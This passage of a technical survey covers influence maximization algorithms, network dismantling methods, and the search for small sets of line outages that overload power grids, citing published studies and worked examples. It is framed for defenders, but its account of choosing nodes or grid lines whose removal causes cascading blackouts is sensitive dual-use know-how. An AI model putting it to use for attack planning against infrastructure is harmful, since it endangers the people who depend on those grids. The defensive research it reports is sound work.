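Mossel and Roch's idea was to use a threshold θ for the cascade from A but 1 − θ for the cascade from B. A uniform draw has the same distribution either way, so the expected sizes don't change. The natural proof would instead use the same thresholds in all four cascades and check that A or B alone activates every node the combined seeds activate. This fails when A = {u}, B = {w} and v has a threshold of 0.7, because only the combined seeds activate v. With the reversal, v has a threshold of 0.3 in the cascade from B, so w activates it. The full proof adds the seeds in stages and reverses the thresholds only in the last one,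 since it also has to keep track of the nodes that both cascades activate.

The theorem reduces a question about the whole network to one about single nodes, which is much easier to test. Greedy selection keeps its guarantee if, for every node, each additional active neighbour raises the chance of activating by less than the one before. This condition holds, for example, for people who become harder to persuade with each friend they turn down, but not for a bank that can absorb one counterparty's failure and would fail after three. Node c in the five-node network is an extreme violation, since f_c is 0 when only a or b has failed and 1 when both have. Random thresholds alone therefore don't guarantee submodularity, which also depends on how each node's chance of activating grows with its active neighbours.

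The guarantee also holds when some nodes count for more than others. Kempe and colleagues extended a version of it to campaigns that influence people partially instead of activating them outright. They also handled cascades in which active nodes can become inactive again, provided each node draws a new threshold at every step.

### Making the search fast

The plain method is slow. Choosing 30 seeds among 10,748 physicists takes about 3.2 billion simulations if each candidate is simulated 10,000 times for every seed chosen. Researchers have since greatly reduced the computation needed, mostly by using submodularity a second time.

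CELF, which Leskovec and colleagues introduced in 2007, avoids most of the repeated work. It stores how much each node added when last checked. Under submodularity, this old gain is an upper limit on the node's current gain. Suppose the best remaining nodes had gains of 40, 12 and 9 in the last round. If rechecking the top node gives 35, CELF can choose it without rechecking the others, since none of them can add more than 12. CELF makes the same choices as the plain method and keeps the guarantee, although in the worst case it is no faster. Under fixed thresholds the shortcut is unsafe because a node's gain can rise, as b's does in the five-node network once a has failed.

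A larger improvement came from Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, who run the cascade backwards. Their algorithm picks a node at random and follows its incoming links in reverse, flipping a coin for each link as it goes. The nodes it finds are those that would have activated the chosen node, and they form a reverse-reachable set. If R is such a set and the network has n nodes, then for any seed set S,

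σ(S) = n × P(S contains a member of R).

In the three-node network, the reverse-reachable set of u always contains the seed u, the set of v contains it half the time, and the set of w never does. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the number of nodes, three, gives 1.5, the expected spread in the table. A node that appears in many reverse-reachable sets is therefore a good seed. The algorithm collects a large sample of these sets, picks the node that appears in the most, discards the sets containing it and repeats. It uses the same sample to choose every seed, so it does not need to simulate each candidate separately.

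Borgs and colleagues stop collecting sets once the total work reaches a limit, instead of fixing the number of sets beforehand. Large sets take more work to collect, but they appear only when some nodes are very influential, and high influence takes fewer samples to estimate, so the two effects roughly cancel. The sample still has to grow with k, because the estimates must be accurate for all of the roughly n^k possible seed sets at once.

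Their conference paper left out this factor of k, and they later corrected it. Seddighin showed that the correction was necessary, using a network with one large ring and many small ones, where every link always transmits. The best plan is one seed per ring. Backward searches that land in the large ring are so long that they use up the budget before the algorithm has sampled most of the small rings. Without the factor of k in the budget, the result can be as low as a k^(−1/4) fraction of the optimum, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

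Tang, Xiao and Shi made the idea practical with an algorithm called TIM in *Influence Maximization* (2014), and followed it with IMM in *Influence Maximization in Near-Linear Time* (2015). IMM keeps doubling its sample until the seeds it finds give a reliable lower limit on the best possible spread, then calculates how many sets it needs. Its running time has the same form as TIM's, but *A Survey on Influence Maximization in a Social Network* (2018) reports that IMM was faster in tests and reached a similar number of nodes.

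Wei Chen (2018) pointed out a gap in IMM's proof in *An Issue in the Martingale Analysis of the Influence Maximization Algorithm IMM*. The proof treats the sample size as fixed, but the algorithm chooses the size by looking at the sample, so the resulting sets are not quite a fair sample. The original argument therefore didn't prove the stated guarantee, though this doesn't mean that IMM picks bad seeds. One of IMM's authors acknowledged the problem. One remedy is to discard the sets once the size is settled and collect the same number again, which restores the guarantee and slightly increases the running time.

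Two papers from September 2026 removed the factor of k. Seddighin selects the seeds in phases, and in each phase collects new reverse-reachable sets from the part of the problem that the existing seeds don't cover. Zhang (2026), in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, uses at most a fraction ε/3 of the budget on seeds drawn at random, favouring nodes with many incoming links. A backward search can stop as soon as it meets one of these seeds, because the final seeds already cover the set it is building. The random seeds don't have to be influential, because they use little of the budget and save a great deal of searching. Zhang developed the result with the language model GPT-6 Astra ultra, and credits Seddighin, who had circulated a draft in June, with the first such algorithm.

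The table compares running times, without constant factors, for a network with n nodes and m links. Each method guarantees an approximation ratio of 1 − 1/e − ε, with the stated probability where one is given.

| Method | Running time | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with simulation | at least mnk, times a power of 1/ε | Depends on the number of simulations |
| Original reverse-reachable sampling, corrected | (m + n) k log n / ε² | 3/5 per run, higher with repeats |
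| TIM, and IMM after the fix | (m + n)(k + ℓ) log n / ε² | 1 − 1/n^ℓ, where the user chooses ℓ |
| Zhang's random seeds | (m + n) log(2n/δ) / ε³ | 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ |

The gain from the newest methods depends on the number of seeds, k. For 1,000 seeds in a network of a million nodes, the factor of k in TIM's bound greatly increases the running time. But Zhang's bound has an extra factor of 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1 it improves on TIM's only when k is above roughly ten, if the constants are similar. For trigger sets of three or five members, the older methods are probably just as good. It is more useful to a defender that any of these methods can handle very large networks, as long as the cascade follows a rule they cover.

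### The fewest seeds for a required spread

Defenders usually want to know how few seeds are enough, not what a given number can do. The greedy method can answer this too, by adding seeds until the expected spread reaches a required level Q. The guarantee comes from the same argument about gaps. Suppose the best set that reaches Q has k members. Each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after i steps the gap is at most

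Q (1 − 1/k)^i ≤ Q e^(−i/k).

The method therefore needs at most about k ln(1/η) seeds to reach all but a small fraction η of Q. If ten well-chosen seeds have an expected spread of 1,000, the greedy method reaches at least 990 with no more than 44. If every link either always or never transmits, the spread is a whole number, so the method has reached Q once the shortfall is below one. This takes at most about k ln Q seeds, or roughly seven times the minimum when Q is 1,000.

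This bound is for the worst case, and the method often does better. It is also close to the best possible general guarantee, because the problem includes set cover as a special case, and no efficient algorithm for set cover can guarantee a factor better than about ln n unless P = NP. A logarithmic factor is still far better than what is possible with fixed thresholds, where Chen's 2009 result rules out guaranteeing a factor of any fixed power of log n under a standard assumption.

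The guarantee applies to the average size of a cascade, but a trigger set under a random rule is one that causes a system-wide cascade with high enough probability. That probability isn't submodular, even under the independent cascade model. In the three-node network, suppose a cascade counts as system-wide only if all three nodes are active. Seeding u or w alone has no chance of causing one, but seeding both has a 75% chance.

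The two aims can require quite different seeds. In the five-node network with link probability 1/2, {a, b} has the largest expected cascade of any pair, 3.59 nodes, but brings down all of c, d and e only 28% of the time. The pair {c, d} has an expected cascade of 2.75 nodes but brings down all three 75% of the time.

When "system-wide" means that at least Q nodes are active, a partial remedy is to count only the first Q active nodes in each cascade. Cascades far larger than Q then can't offset small ones in the average. This capped size is monotone and submodular in the final set of active nodes, so Mossel and Roch's theorem applies to its average and the greedy guarantee still holds. If the average capped size reaches 99% of Q, then at least 90% of cascades reach at least 90% of Q. This works well for finding seeds that almost always start a large cascade. It is much less informative about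 seeds that start one only a tenth of the time, which may be just as important to a defender.

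## Computer experiments on breaking networks by removing nodes

Greedy seed selection needs a rule for how failures spread, but network dismantling needs only a map of the links. Many physicists have studied dismantling, the problem of finding the fewest nodes an attacker has to remove to break a network into small pieces.

A connected component is a group of nodes that can all reach one another along links. Most large networks have a giant component, which contains a large share of the nodes. Researchers usually score a dismantling method by the share of nodes it removes before the largest remaining component shrinks to a target size. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) lists targets of 1%, 10%, 18% and 80% of the original network, so figures from different papers often aren't comparable.

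To split a network into single nodes, the attacker must remove a vertex cover, a set that includes at least one end of every link. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, and Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues proved in *Network dismantling* (2016) that the problem remains NP-hard when larger pieces are allowed. All the methods below are therefore heuristics.

### Random failures and attacks on hubs

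*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links joined random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had close to four links. In the other, new nodes attached mainly to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few large hubs. In the network with hubs, removing a random 5% of the nodes left the average distance between nodes unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it.

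When the attack removed the most linked nodes first, the giant component collapsed after about 18% of nodes were gone in the network with hubs and 28% in the other. The same attack broke up a 6,209-node map of the Internet after removing about 3% of its nodes, and a sample of 325,729 web pages after removing 6.7%. Under random removal, the network with hubs had no clear breaking point and shrank as single nodes broke off.

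Recounting the links after each removal makes the attack stronger, because a hub that has lost its neighbours no longer matters. In *NetBreaker*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran 30 methods on 185 networks with a target of 10%. Recounting lowered the median share of nodes removed from 20.0% to 16.1%, while random removal needed 77.3%.

### Collective influence

The number of links says nothing about where those links lead. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed a score that also looks further out. If node i has k(i) links, its collective influence at radius ℓ is

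CI(i) = (k(i) − 1) × Σ (k(j) − 1),

where the sum runs over the nodes j exactly ℓ steps away from i. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, updates the scores and repeats.

The formula comes from counting walks that never immediately retrace a link. In a network with few short loops, a giant component survives only if the number of these walks grows exponentially with their length. The score estimates how much removing a node would slow that growth.

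An artificial example shows what the radius does. Two groups each have 50 agents, all linked to one another within their group. One more agent, the bridge, is linked to five members of each group. Removing the bridge leaves two pieces of 50. But the bridge has the fewest links of all 101 agents. An attacker who worked down a list of agents ranked from most links to fewest would start with the bridge's ten contacts, and would need six to nine removals to leave no piece larger than 50.

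| Agent | Links | Score at radius 1 | Score at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 10 | 4,410 | 38,880 |
| A contact of the bridge | 50 | 115,885 | 12,005 |
| Any other member | 49 | 113,136 | 432 |

The bridge ranks last at radius 1 and first at radius 2, because only the radius-2 score includes most of both groups. The theory behind the formula doesn't cover these groups because they have many short loops, but the calculation shows how a node with few links can outrank hubs.

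Morone and Makse emphasized such "weak nodes". They also found that hubs in a Twitter network tended to link to one another, so the effects of removing them overlapped. Breaking up that network took about 50% more removals when nodes were ranked by measures such as number of links than when they were ranked by collective influence.

### Breaking the loops first

Trees, which have no loops, can be broken into small pieces by removing relatively few nodes. To leave no piece larger than C nodes, an attacker has to remove at most one node in every C + 1, so cutting a tree of a million nodes into pieces of at most 1,000 takes no more than 999 removals. Braunstein and colleagues therefore break all the loops in a network first, then break up the remaining trees.

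One can test whether a set of removals breaks every loop by removing the set and then repeatedly stripping away nodes with at most one link left. If no nodes remain, no loop survived. This stripping is a cascade under the fixed-threshold model, with each node failing once all but one of its neighbours have failed. A set that breaks every loop is therefore exactly a contagious set for thresholds one below each node's number of links, just as a vertex cover is a contagious set for thresholds equal to that number.

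The method of Braunstein and colleagues, called Min-Sum, has three stages:

1. For each link, estimate the cost of every possible pair of times at which its two ends could drop out of the stripping process. Update these estimates from the neighbouring links until they settle, then remove the nodes that the cheapest solution needs as seeds.
2. Cut up any trees that are still too large.
3. Put back nodes whose return doesn't make the largest piece much bigger.

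The third stage matters in networks with many short loops. In the two groups of 50, breaking every loop takes 96 removals, although removing the bridge alone splits the network.

On a random network with 78,125 nodes and an average of 3.5 links per node, Min-Sum removed 17.8% of the nodes, compared with 20.6% for collective influence. The theoretical optimum is about 17.5%, so little improvement is possible on networks of this kind. On a Twitter network of 532,000 nodes, the two methods removed 3.4% and 5.6%. Much of the gap on the Twitter network comes from putting removed nodes back. The same step reduced the set found by collective influence by 32%, which would bring it down to about 3.8% of the nodes.

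Zdeborová, Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Fast and simple decycling and dismantling of networks*, found a much simpler method, CoreHD, that does nearly as well. It strips away branches that hang off the rest of the network and belong to no loop, removes the node with the most links in what is left, and repeats. This avoids wasting early removals on hubs that lie on those branches. CoreHD then cuts up the remaining trees and puts nodes back in much the same way as Min-Sum.

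The table gives the percentage of nodes each method removes. The first two columns use a target of about 1% of the network, and the last uses 10%. BPD is another method that breaks loops by passing estimates along links. FINDER and MIND are learned methods.

| Method | Random network, 3.5 links on average | Western US power grid, 4,941 nodes | Median in *NetBreaker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links, recounted | 22.3 | – | 16.1 |
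| Collective influence | 20.1 | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| CoreHD | 18.5 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| Min-Sum | 17.8 | – | 10.9 |
| BPD | 17.8 | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| FINDER | – | – | 15.3 |
| MIND | – | – | 14.7 |

In the grid, that means 476 nodes for collective influence, 327 for CoreHD and 320 for BPD.

### Good sets are not lists of good nodes

Braunstein and colleagues tested whether a good dismantling set is just a collection of individually important nodes. They ran Min-Sum 1,000 times on the same random network, breaking ties differently each time. The sets differed in size by at most 40 nodes, but two sets typically shared only about 82% of their nodes. They then ranked the nodes by how often they appeared in these sets and removed the most frequent ones first. If nodes were important individually, this method should have needed fewer removals than any single run. It needed 20.1% of the nodes, compared with 17.8%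 for the individual runs.

A likely reason is that many nodes are substitutes for one another. If removing either of two nodes would break a loop, each may appear in half the sets, and a ranking can include both or neither.

In random networks, other nodes can also almost always take the place of those with few links. In a random network with an average of six links per node, a typical Min-Sum set included about 460 nodes with four links or fewer. When Braunstein and colleagues barred all such nodes from removal, the best set they found grew by only about 50 nodes, or 0.2%. Nodes with few links can still be useful, and in a case like the bridge one of them can be decisive.

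### Learned methods

In 2020, Fan and colleagues introduced FINDER, which treats dismantling a network as a game. Each move removes a node, and the score depends on the size of the largest component after each move. A neural network summarises each node's surroundings and estimates the long-run value of removing it. They trained it on games played on small artificial networks of 30 to 50 nodes, then ran it on real networks with up to millions of nodes without further training.

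In a network of 62 people connected with the September 11 attacks, removing 14 nodes chosen by FINDER left nine nodes in the largest connected piece. Removing 16 nodes left 14 in the largest piece when they were chosen by number of links, and 18 when they were chosen by collective influence. Across nine real networks, FINDER's advantage was small when all nodes had the same removal cost and large when costs differed, because the older methods tended to pick nodes with high removal costs.

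FINDER starts from hand-chosen features of the network. In *Learning Network Dismantling without Handcrafted Inputs*, Tian, Ferraro and colleagues (2025) present MIND, a method that does not use such features, and train it on 10,000 artificial networks with more varied structure. They measured the area under the curve of largest-component size against nodes removed, so that early damage counts as well as the final total. Lower scores are better. With MIND's average set to 100, the next best methods scored 104 and 108.

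*NetBreaker* reports less favourable results for learned methods. BPD, CoreHD and Min-Sum did best on the number of removals, and no learned method consistently beat them. MIND finished on only 85% of the networks, while FINDER finished on all of them but removed more nodes. One of FINDER's creators co-wrote *NetBreaker*, so the assessment doesn't come from a rival group. The benchmark also included a method in which a language model writes and improves a scoring program for each network. This method took a median of 4,676 seconds, compared with less than two for CoreHD and BPD, and removed a median of 19.5% of nodes.

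Removing the node that lies on the most shortest paths, recomputed at every step, did slightly better than CoreHD on the networks where it finished, with a median of 10.3%, but it didn't finish on any network of more than 100,000 nodes. CoreHD is probably the sensible default for a defender with a large network. Researchers are still combining methods. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026), for example, joins collective influence with loop-breaking.

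### Whether disconnection stands for failure

Artime and colleagues state the assumption behind this work, that a system must be globally connected to function. This is close to the truth for a communication network. But being connected is at most a minimum requirement, since a power grid can black out while nearly all its lines are still in place.

The western US grid shows how much the assumption matters, although the two experiments on it had different targets. BPD needed 320 removals to break the grid into pieces of under 1% of its size. In Motter and Lai's model of the same grid, where load follows shortest paths, removing a single node, one of the most heavily loaded, cut the largest component to less than half its size, even when every node could carry twice its initial load.

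The choice of node also mattered. Removing one of the nodes with the most links did not start a global cascade, because this grid's links are spread fairly evenly across nodes while its loads are not. The experiment isn't a test against real power flow, since electricity doesn't follow shortest paths.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared structural measures of damage with simulated blackouts. They used 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard 300-node test grid. After each set of removals, they computed two structural measures, the average distance between nodes and the connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. They also simulated the blackout with simplified power-flow equations, relays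 that disconnect overloaded lines, and generators that adjust or shut down when part of the grid splits off.

Averaged over many runs, the measures all showed that targeted attacks do more harm than random failures. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused blackouts averaging 72% of load, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. The last figure contradicted a widely reported claim that attacks on lightly loaded nodes are especially dangerous.

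For individual attacks, connectivity loss and blackout size agreed poorly. Their correlation was 0.48 over all simulations, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The correlation ranged from 0.14 for attacks on the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths to 0.62 for attacks on the nodes with the most links. Many attacks with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. Connectivity loss gave only a rough lower bound on blackout size, because it measures the initial damage but not the cascade.

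Which attack was worst also depended on the measure. It was removing the nodes on the largest number of shortest paths when damage was measured by average distance, those with the most links when measured by connectivity loss, and those carrying the most power in the blackout model. A defender who could protect only ten substations might well choose different ones depending on the measure. Hines and colleagues used a simplified grid model and compared ranked lists without searching for the worst set, so their percentages are rough. The poor match between individual attacks is harder to attribute to these limitations, since it appeared across 40 areas.

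*Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) notes that structural searches need far less data than physical models, which are often too slow for large systems and many failure scenarios. Structural searches are still a good choice when the harm is disconnection itself, as when an attacker wants to stop messages getting through or a health agency with few vaccines wants to confine an infection to small groups. They can also give a rough first list of nodes to examine when nobody has data on flows or capacities.

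They are much less suitable for finding small trigger sets in systems that carry load. Identifying the dangerous pairs of branches that Rezaei and colleagues found in the Polish grid requires the power-flow equations. Losing two branches rarely breaks a large grid into small pieces, so a search that scores sets by how much they fragment the network would probably miss most of these pairs.

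## Optimization and screening for multiple outages in power grids

The loss of two power lines can overload a third, depending on how much power they were carrying and where it goes afterwards. Engineers usually work this out with the DC power-flow equations, a linear approximation to the physics of alternating-current (AC) grids. Computers can solve these equations very quickly, so most searches for dangerous sets of outages use them.

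### How the loss of one line overloads others

Each node i in the grid has a phase angle θ(i), which describes the timing of its voltage wave. Each line has a reactance x(i,j), which measures how strongly it opposes the flow of power between nodes i and j. The flow along the line is

f(i,j) = (θ(i) − θ(j)) / x(i,j).

At every node, the power flowing out minus the power flowing in must equal the power generated there minus the power used there. If the grid is connected and total generation equals total demand, only one set of flows satisfies these equations. The equations don't include line capacities, so the flow on a line can exceed what the line can safely carry. To prevent this, the operator has to change the generation, the demand or the network.

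Suppose three routes connect a group of power stations to a city that uses 110 megawatts, and their total reactances are 1, 2 and 3. Power divides in inverse proportion to reactance, so the routes carry 60, 30 and 20 megawatts. If a line on the first route fails, the second and third carry 66 and 44. Every line on those two routes then carries more power, even if it is hundreds of kilometres from the failure. If the third route has a capacity of 60 megawatts, it stays within its limit when either of the other routes fails, but is overloaded when both fail, because it would have to carry all 110.

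The DC equations treat voltages as fixed and assume that phase angles differ little between neighbouring nodes. Both assumptions are reasonable in normal operation but less so in a grid under stress.

### The size of the search

The Polish grid model with 2,896 branches has about 4.2 million pairs, 4.0 billion triples and 1.7 × 10^15 sets of five. At 1,000 power-flow calculations per second, checking all the pairs would take 70 minutes, the triples 47 days and the sets of five about 54,000 years.

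With more realistic physics, testing even pairs of outages takes a lot of computing time. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (Gràcia-Calvo, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested all single and double outages of lines, transformers and generators in a standard 118-node test grid. For each one, it looked for a workable AC operating point, then checked whether the grid had split and whether small disturbances would grow. The 57,122 runs, which included each pair in both orders, took about five hours on 384 processor cores. At that rate, testing the pairs in the Polish grid would take about 15 days, and probably longer because each calculation would be larger.

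They classed 9.85% of the runs as severe, far more than the one pair in 7,800 that Rezaei and colleagues found. But they counted any split of the grid as severe, however small the part cut off. Also, a component whose loss is severe by itself makes nearly every pair containing it severe, so a dozen such components would produce almost all of the 9.85%.

### An attacker against an operator

*The N-k Problem in Power Grids* (Bienstock and Verma, 2008) avoids checking every set by treating the problem as a game. An attacker removes some lines. The operator then chooses which generators to run, how much each produces and how much demand to cut off. The attack succeeds if the operator cannot deliver a required share of normal demand without overloading a line. The task is to find a successful attack that removes the fewest lines. Those lines are a minimum trigger set if "system-wide" means that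 deliveries fall below the required share.

The simplest example has three nodes. Generators at nodes 1 and 2 can each produce up to four units, and node 3 needs six. All three lines have the same reactance. Their capacities are one unit between nodes 1 and 2, three between nodes 1 and 3, and five between nodes 2 and 3. Normally each generator sends three units directly to node 3.

Now the attacker removes the line between nodes 1 and 3. If the operator does nothing, generator 1's power goes through node 2, and both remaining lines overload. The operator can't turn generator 1 down far enough, because it produces at least two units whenever it runs and its only remaining line can carry just one, but can switch it off and run generator 2 at full output, which delivers four of the six units. If the required share is half, the attack fails. A model that kept every generator running would wrongly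 count the attack as a success.

Bienstock and Verma also constructed a grid where removing one particular line is a successful attack but removing two lines never is. Once that line is gone, the operator has to run a generator with a high minimum output, and one of the two places that use power receives more than it can take. Removing a suitable second line divides the power more evenly, which makes the attack fail. A search restricted to pairs would therefore find no successful attack, even though removing a single line is enough.

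Sets of two to five lines are the hardest to search. Successful attacks of this size are rare, and when there are none, the algorithm has to rule out every candidate. Single lines are few enough to test one by one. With larger sets, such as sets of eight, many attacks often succeed, so a search tends to find one quickly, though eight simultaneous failures may not be realistic.

Their first method uses integer programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables record whether each line is removed and whether each generator runs. The algorithm repeats these steps:

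1. Find the smallest set of lines not yet ruled out.
2. Look for a response by the operator that delivers the required share of demand.
3. If there is one, use it to derive a constraint that rules out this attack, and usually many others, then return to step 1.
4. If there is none, stop. The attack succeeds, and no smaller one can, because the algorithm has already ruled out every smaller set.

The table gives some of their results, from a single processor core of the time.

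| Grid | Lines | Generators | Required share of demand | Fewest lines for a successful attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 78 | 4 | 75% | 3 | 3 seconds |
| 57 nodes | 78 | 4 | 70% | 5 | 4 minutes |
| 118 nodes | 186 | 17 | 90% | 3 | 3 minutes |
| 118 nodes | 186 | 17 | 84% | 4 | 1.8 hours |
| 118 nodes | 186 | 17 | 80% | More than 4 | 2.2 hours |
| 98 nodes, artificial | 204 | 12 | 88% | 4 | 3.3 days |

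The constraints in step 3 save a lot of work. In the 118-node grid with a required share of 80%, seven rounds ruled out all 48 million sets of four lines. Earlier integer-programming studies had handled at most 79 lines. The running times are hard to generalize because Bienstock and Verma deliberately chose line capacities that made the problems difficult. The minimum number of lines also depends heavily on the definition of failure. In the 57-node grid, lowering the required share from 75% to 70% raised the minimum from three lines to five.

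In the second method, the attacker raises the resistance of lines instead of removing them. The attacker has a fixed budget for these increases and tries to cause the worst possible overload, while generation and demand stay fixed. Giving a line a very high resistance has almost the same effect as removing it. Because resistance can vary continuously, the algorithm can improve an attack in small steps instead of choosing between whole sets of lines. It handled grids with up to 1,368 lines. Runs at that size took 10 to 18 hours, and the optimization software had begun to have numerical trouble. The 118-node grid took less than four minutes.

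The gradual method usually found attacks that concentrated on a few lines. Bienstock and Verma compared it with the integer program on six versions of a 90-line grid with different capacities. In three versions, the three lines with the highest resistance in the gradual method's attack were the ones that the integer program removed. In the other three, removing the high-resistance lines caused a worse overload than removing the integer program's choice. This was possible because the version of the program in this test only approximated the severity of an attack. The gradual method therefore seems good at finding dangerous sets, but it can't prove that no smaller set exists, because it may stop at an attack that no small change improves.

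### What a static model leaves out

Both models are static, meaning they check whether an acceptable state of the grid exists after the attack, but not whether the grid would reach it. In a real blackout, overloaded lines disconnect one after another and power shifts each time, while the operator may be slow to respond or have poor information. An attack that defeats the models' perfect operator would probably defeat a real one too, but an attack that fails in the model might still cause a blackout. The static minimum is therefore likely to be too high, and an overestimate is more dangerous for a defender than an underestimate. Rezaei and colleagues' method, Random Chemistry, instead runs a cascade simulator on each candidate set.

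Static calculations also miss events that last only a few seconds. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) estimates the probability of brief but severe overloads just after common faults such as short circuits. These overloads can cause further instability in a stressed grid, even if the flows would otherwise have settled at safe levels. The method covers only single outages, so it doesn't yet help find dangerous pairs.

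### Screening pairs with outage distribution factors

Operators have to reassess the grid as conditions change, so they often use quick estimates to decide which outages to simulate in detail. Many of these estimates use line outage distribution factors. If line x carries f(x), and its loss changes the flow on line y from f(y) to f′(y), the factor is

L(y,x) = (f′(y) − f(y)) / f(x),

which is the share of x's power that moves to y. In the example with three routes, losing the first moves 60% of its power to the second and 40% to the third. Under the DC equations, these shares depend on the network but not on how much power is flowing, so engineers can compute them once and reuse them until the network changes.

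The factors for single outages also give the exact effect of a double outage in the DC model. If lines x and y both fail, the flow on another line z changes by

[L(z,x)(f(x) + L(x,y)f(y)) + L(z,y)(f(y) + L(y,x)f(x))] / (1 − L(x,y)L(y,x)).

Each failed line sheds its own power plus the share it would have picked up from the other. The denominator corrects for power that would have passed back and forth between them. In the three-route example, the third route gains 24 megawatts if only the first fails and 7.5 if only the second fails. If both fail, it gains 90, almost three times the sum of the separate gains.

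Tiwari, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization*, measured how often losing two lines together is worse than the sum of losing each alone, using a 39-node model of the New England grid. Their severity score is the sum of the squared line loadings, each as a share of capacity. For 115 of the 562 pairs of lines whose loss left the grid connected, the increase in severity was more than 5% above the sum of the two separate increases. For the worst pair, it was more than seven times the sum. A list of the worst single outages can therefore miss many of the worst pairs. Rankings based on network structure were little help, since their correlation with the electrical severity of single outages was only about 0.2.

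Turitsyn and Kaplunovich (2012), in *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem*, found a way to clear most pairs without checking their effect on every line. For each line x, let B(x) be the largest share of any other line's spare capacity that the loss of x would use up. For each pair, a factor A(x,y) measures how much the loss of y amplifies the effect of losing x. When these factors are positive, as they usually are, the pair is safe if

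A(x,y)B(x) + A(y,x)B(y) ≤ 1.

The test assumes that the worst effects of both outages fall on the same line. If even that wouldn't cause an overload, the algorithm can discard the pair. It also discards combinations of an outage and a line limit that can't be part of any overload. This lowers some of the B values, so the next round can discard more pairs.

They tested the method on a version of the Polish grid with 3,269 lines. *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment* (Kaplunovich and Turitsyn, 2013) then extended the method to the grid's 204 generators. The table shows how many pairs remained after each round.

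| | Pairs of lines | Pairs of generators |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,341,546 | 20,706 |
| After one round | 17,928 | 189 |
| After two rounds | 6,128 | 114 |
| Pairs that cause an overload | 524 | 89 |

A check of every pair confirmed that the pruning had kept all the dangerous ones, meaning those that overload at least one line, whether or not a blackout follows. The pruning is mathematically guaranteed to keep them, unlike methods that rank pairs likely to be dangerous, but the guarantee holds only within the DC model. The method for lines also sets aside pairs that split the grid. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn left open whether it can handle larger sets without the work growing exponentially with their size.

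The number of dangerous pairs can rise sharply with demand. When Kaplunovich and Turitsyn increased generation and demand throughout the grid by 5%, dangerous generator pairs rose from 89 to 1,473. At 10% there were 5,492, more than a quarter of all pairs. Most of them overloaded the same line, which was already close to its limit. A list of dangerous pairs can therefore go out of date within hours.

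### Lines that fail and lines that start cascades

Yang and colleagues allowed for these changes by using 46 snapshots of the US and southern Canadian grid from 2008 to 2013, which covered different seasons and both high and low demand. Their simulation removed three random lines. The remaining lines warmed up according to how much power they carried, and the first to overheat disconnected. The simulation then recalculated the flows with the DC equations and repeated the process until no line overheated.

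Only 10.8% of the links in the grid ever failed from overload, where a link means all the parallel lines between two sites. A fifth of those links, or about 2% of all links, accounted for 85% of the overload failures. Links that belong to no loop almost never overloaded, because power can't reroute through them. Many more lines went dead without overloading, because other failures had cut off their supply.

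For each snapshot, Yang and colleagues define a vulnerable set as the lines that overloaded in clearly more than 0.05% of the simulations. In Texas it contained 48 of about 7,600 lines on average. The vulnerable set differs from a trigger set because it contains the lines that fail during cascades, whatever started them. In the five-node network, it would contain c, d and e but not a or b, so someone who knew only the vulnerable set would have no reason to suspect the trigger set {a, b}.

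The initial failures behind large cascades tended to be closer to the vulnerable set than those behind small ones, both in geographic distance and in the number of lines between them. This suggests that a search for triggers should start near the vulnerable lines, but it doesn't identify any particular trigger set. Texas alone has about 74 billion possible triples of lines, and Yang and colleagues simulated 5,000 per snapshot. That is enough to show which lines often fail, but it could easily miss a rare and very damaging triple.

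Vulnerable lines also tend to fail in groups. In 24 snapshots of the Texas grid, *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* identified 171 groups of three or more lines that failed together much more often than by chance. More lines generally belonged to these groups when demand was high. Quite different triggers may therefore cause much the same cascade if they reach the same group.

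### Generating dangerous sets for the grid's current state

Even quick screening becomes impractical for large sets if it has to score every combination. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, instead train a model to propose dangerous sets directly, given the grid's current loads and generator settings. Their method has four steps:

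1. Simulate single outages under many operating conditions with the full AC equations, and train a neural network to predict how severe an outage will be.
2. Use this network to score random sets of several outages, keep the sets with the highest scores and simulate those.
3. Train a diffusion model on the results. Models of this type, which many image generators use, start from random noise and refine it step by step, in this case into a set of outages.
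4. During operation, generate a fixed number of candidate sets and simulate each one.

The method guarantees that if B candidates are independent and each has at least a probability p of being severe, the probability that none is severe is at most (1 − p)^B. With p = 5%, 90 candidates give a 99% chance of finding at least one severe set. The operator can choose an acceptable risk and work out how many simulations it requires.

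This guarantee is much weaker than that of Turitsyn and Kaplunovich. It covers at least one severe set, but the grid may have hundreds, and a defender needs to know about the others too. It also fails if the grid enters a state where the model does worse, because p comes from earlier tests. The paper has a separate theorem that most of the candidates will be severe, but its proof misapplies a standard probability bound, so the theorem adds no assurance.

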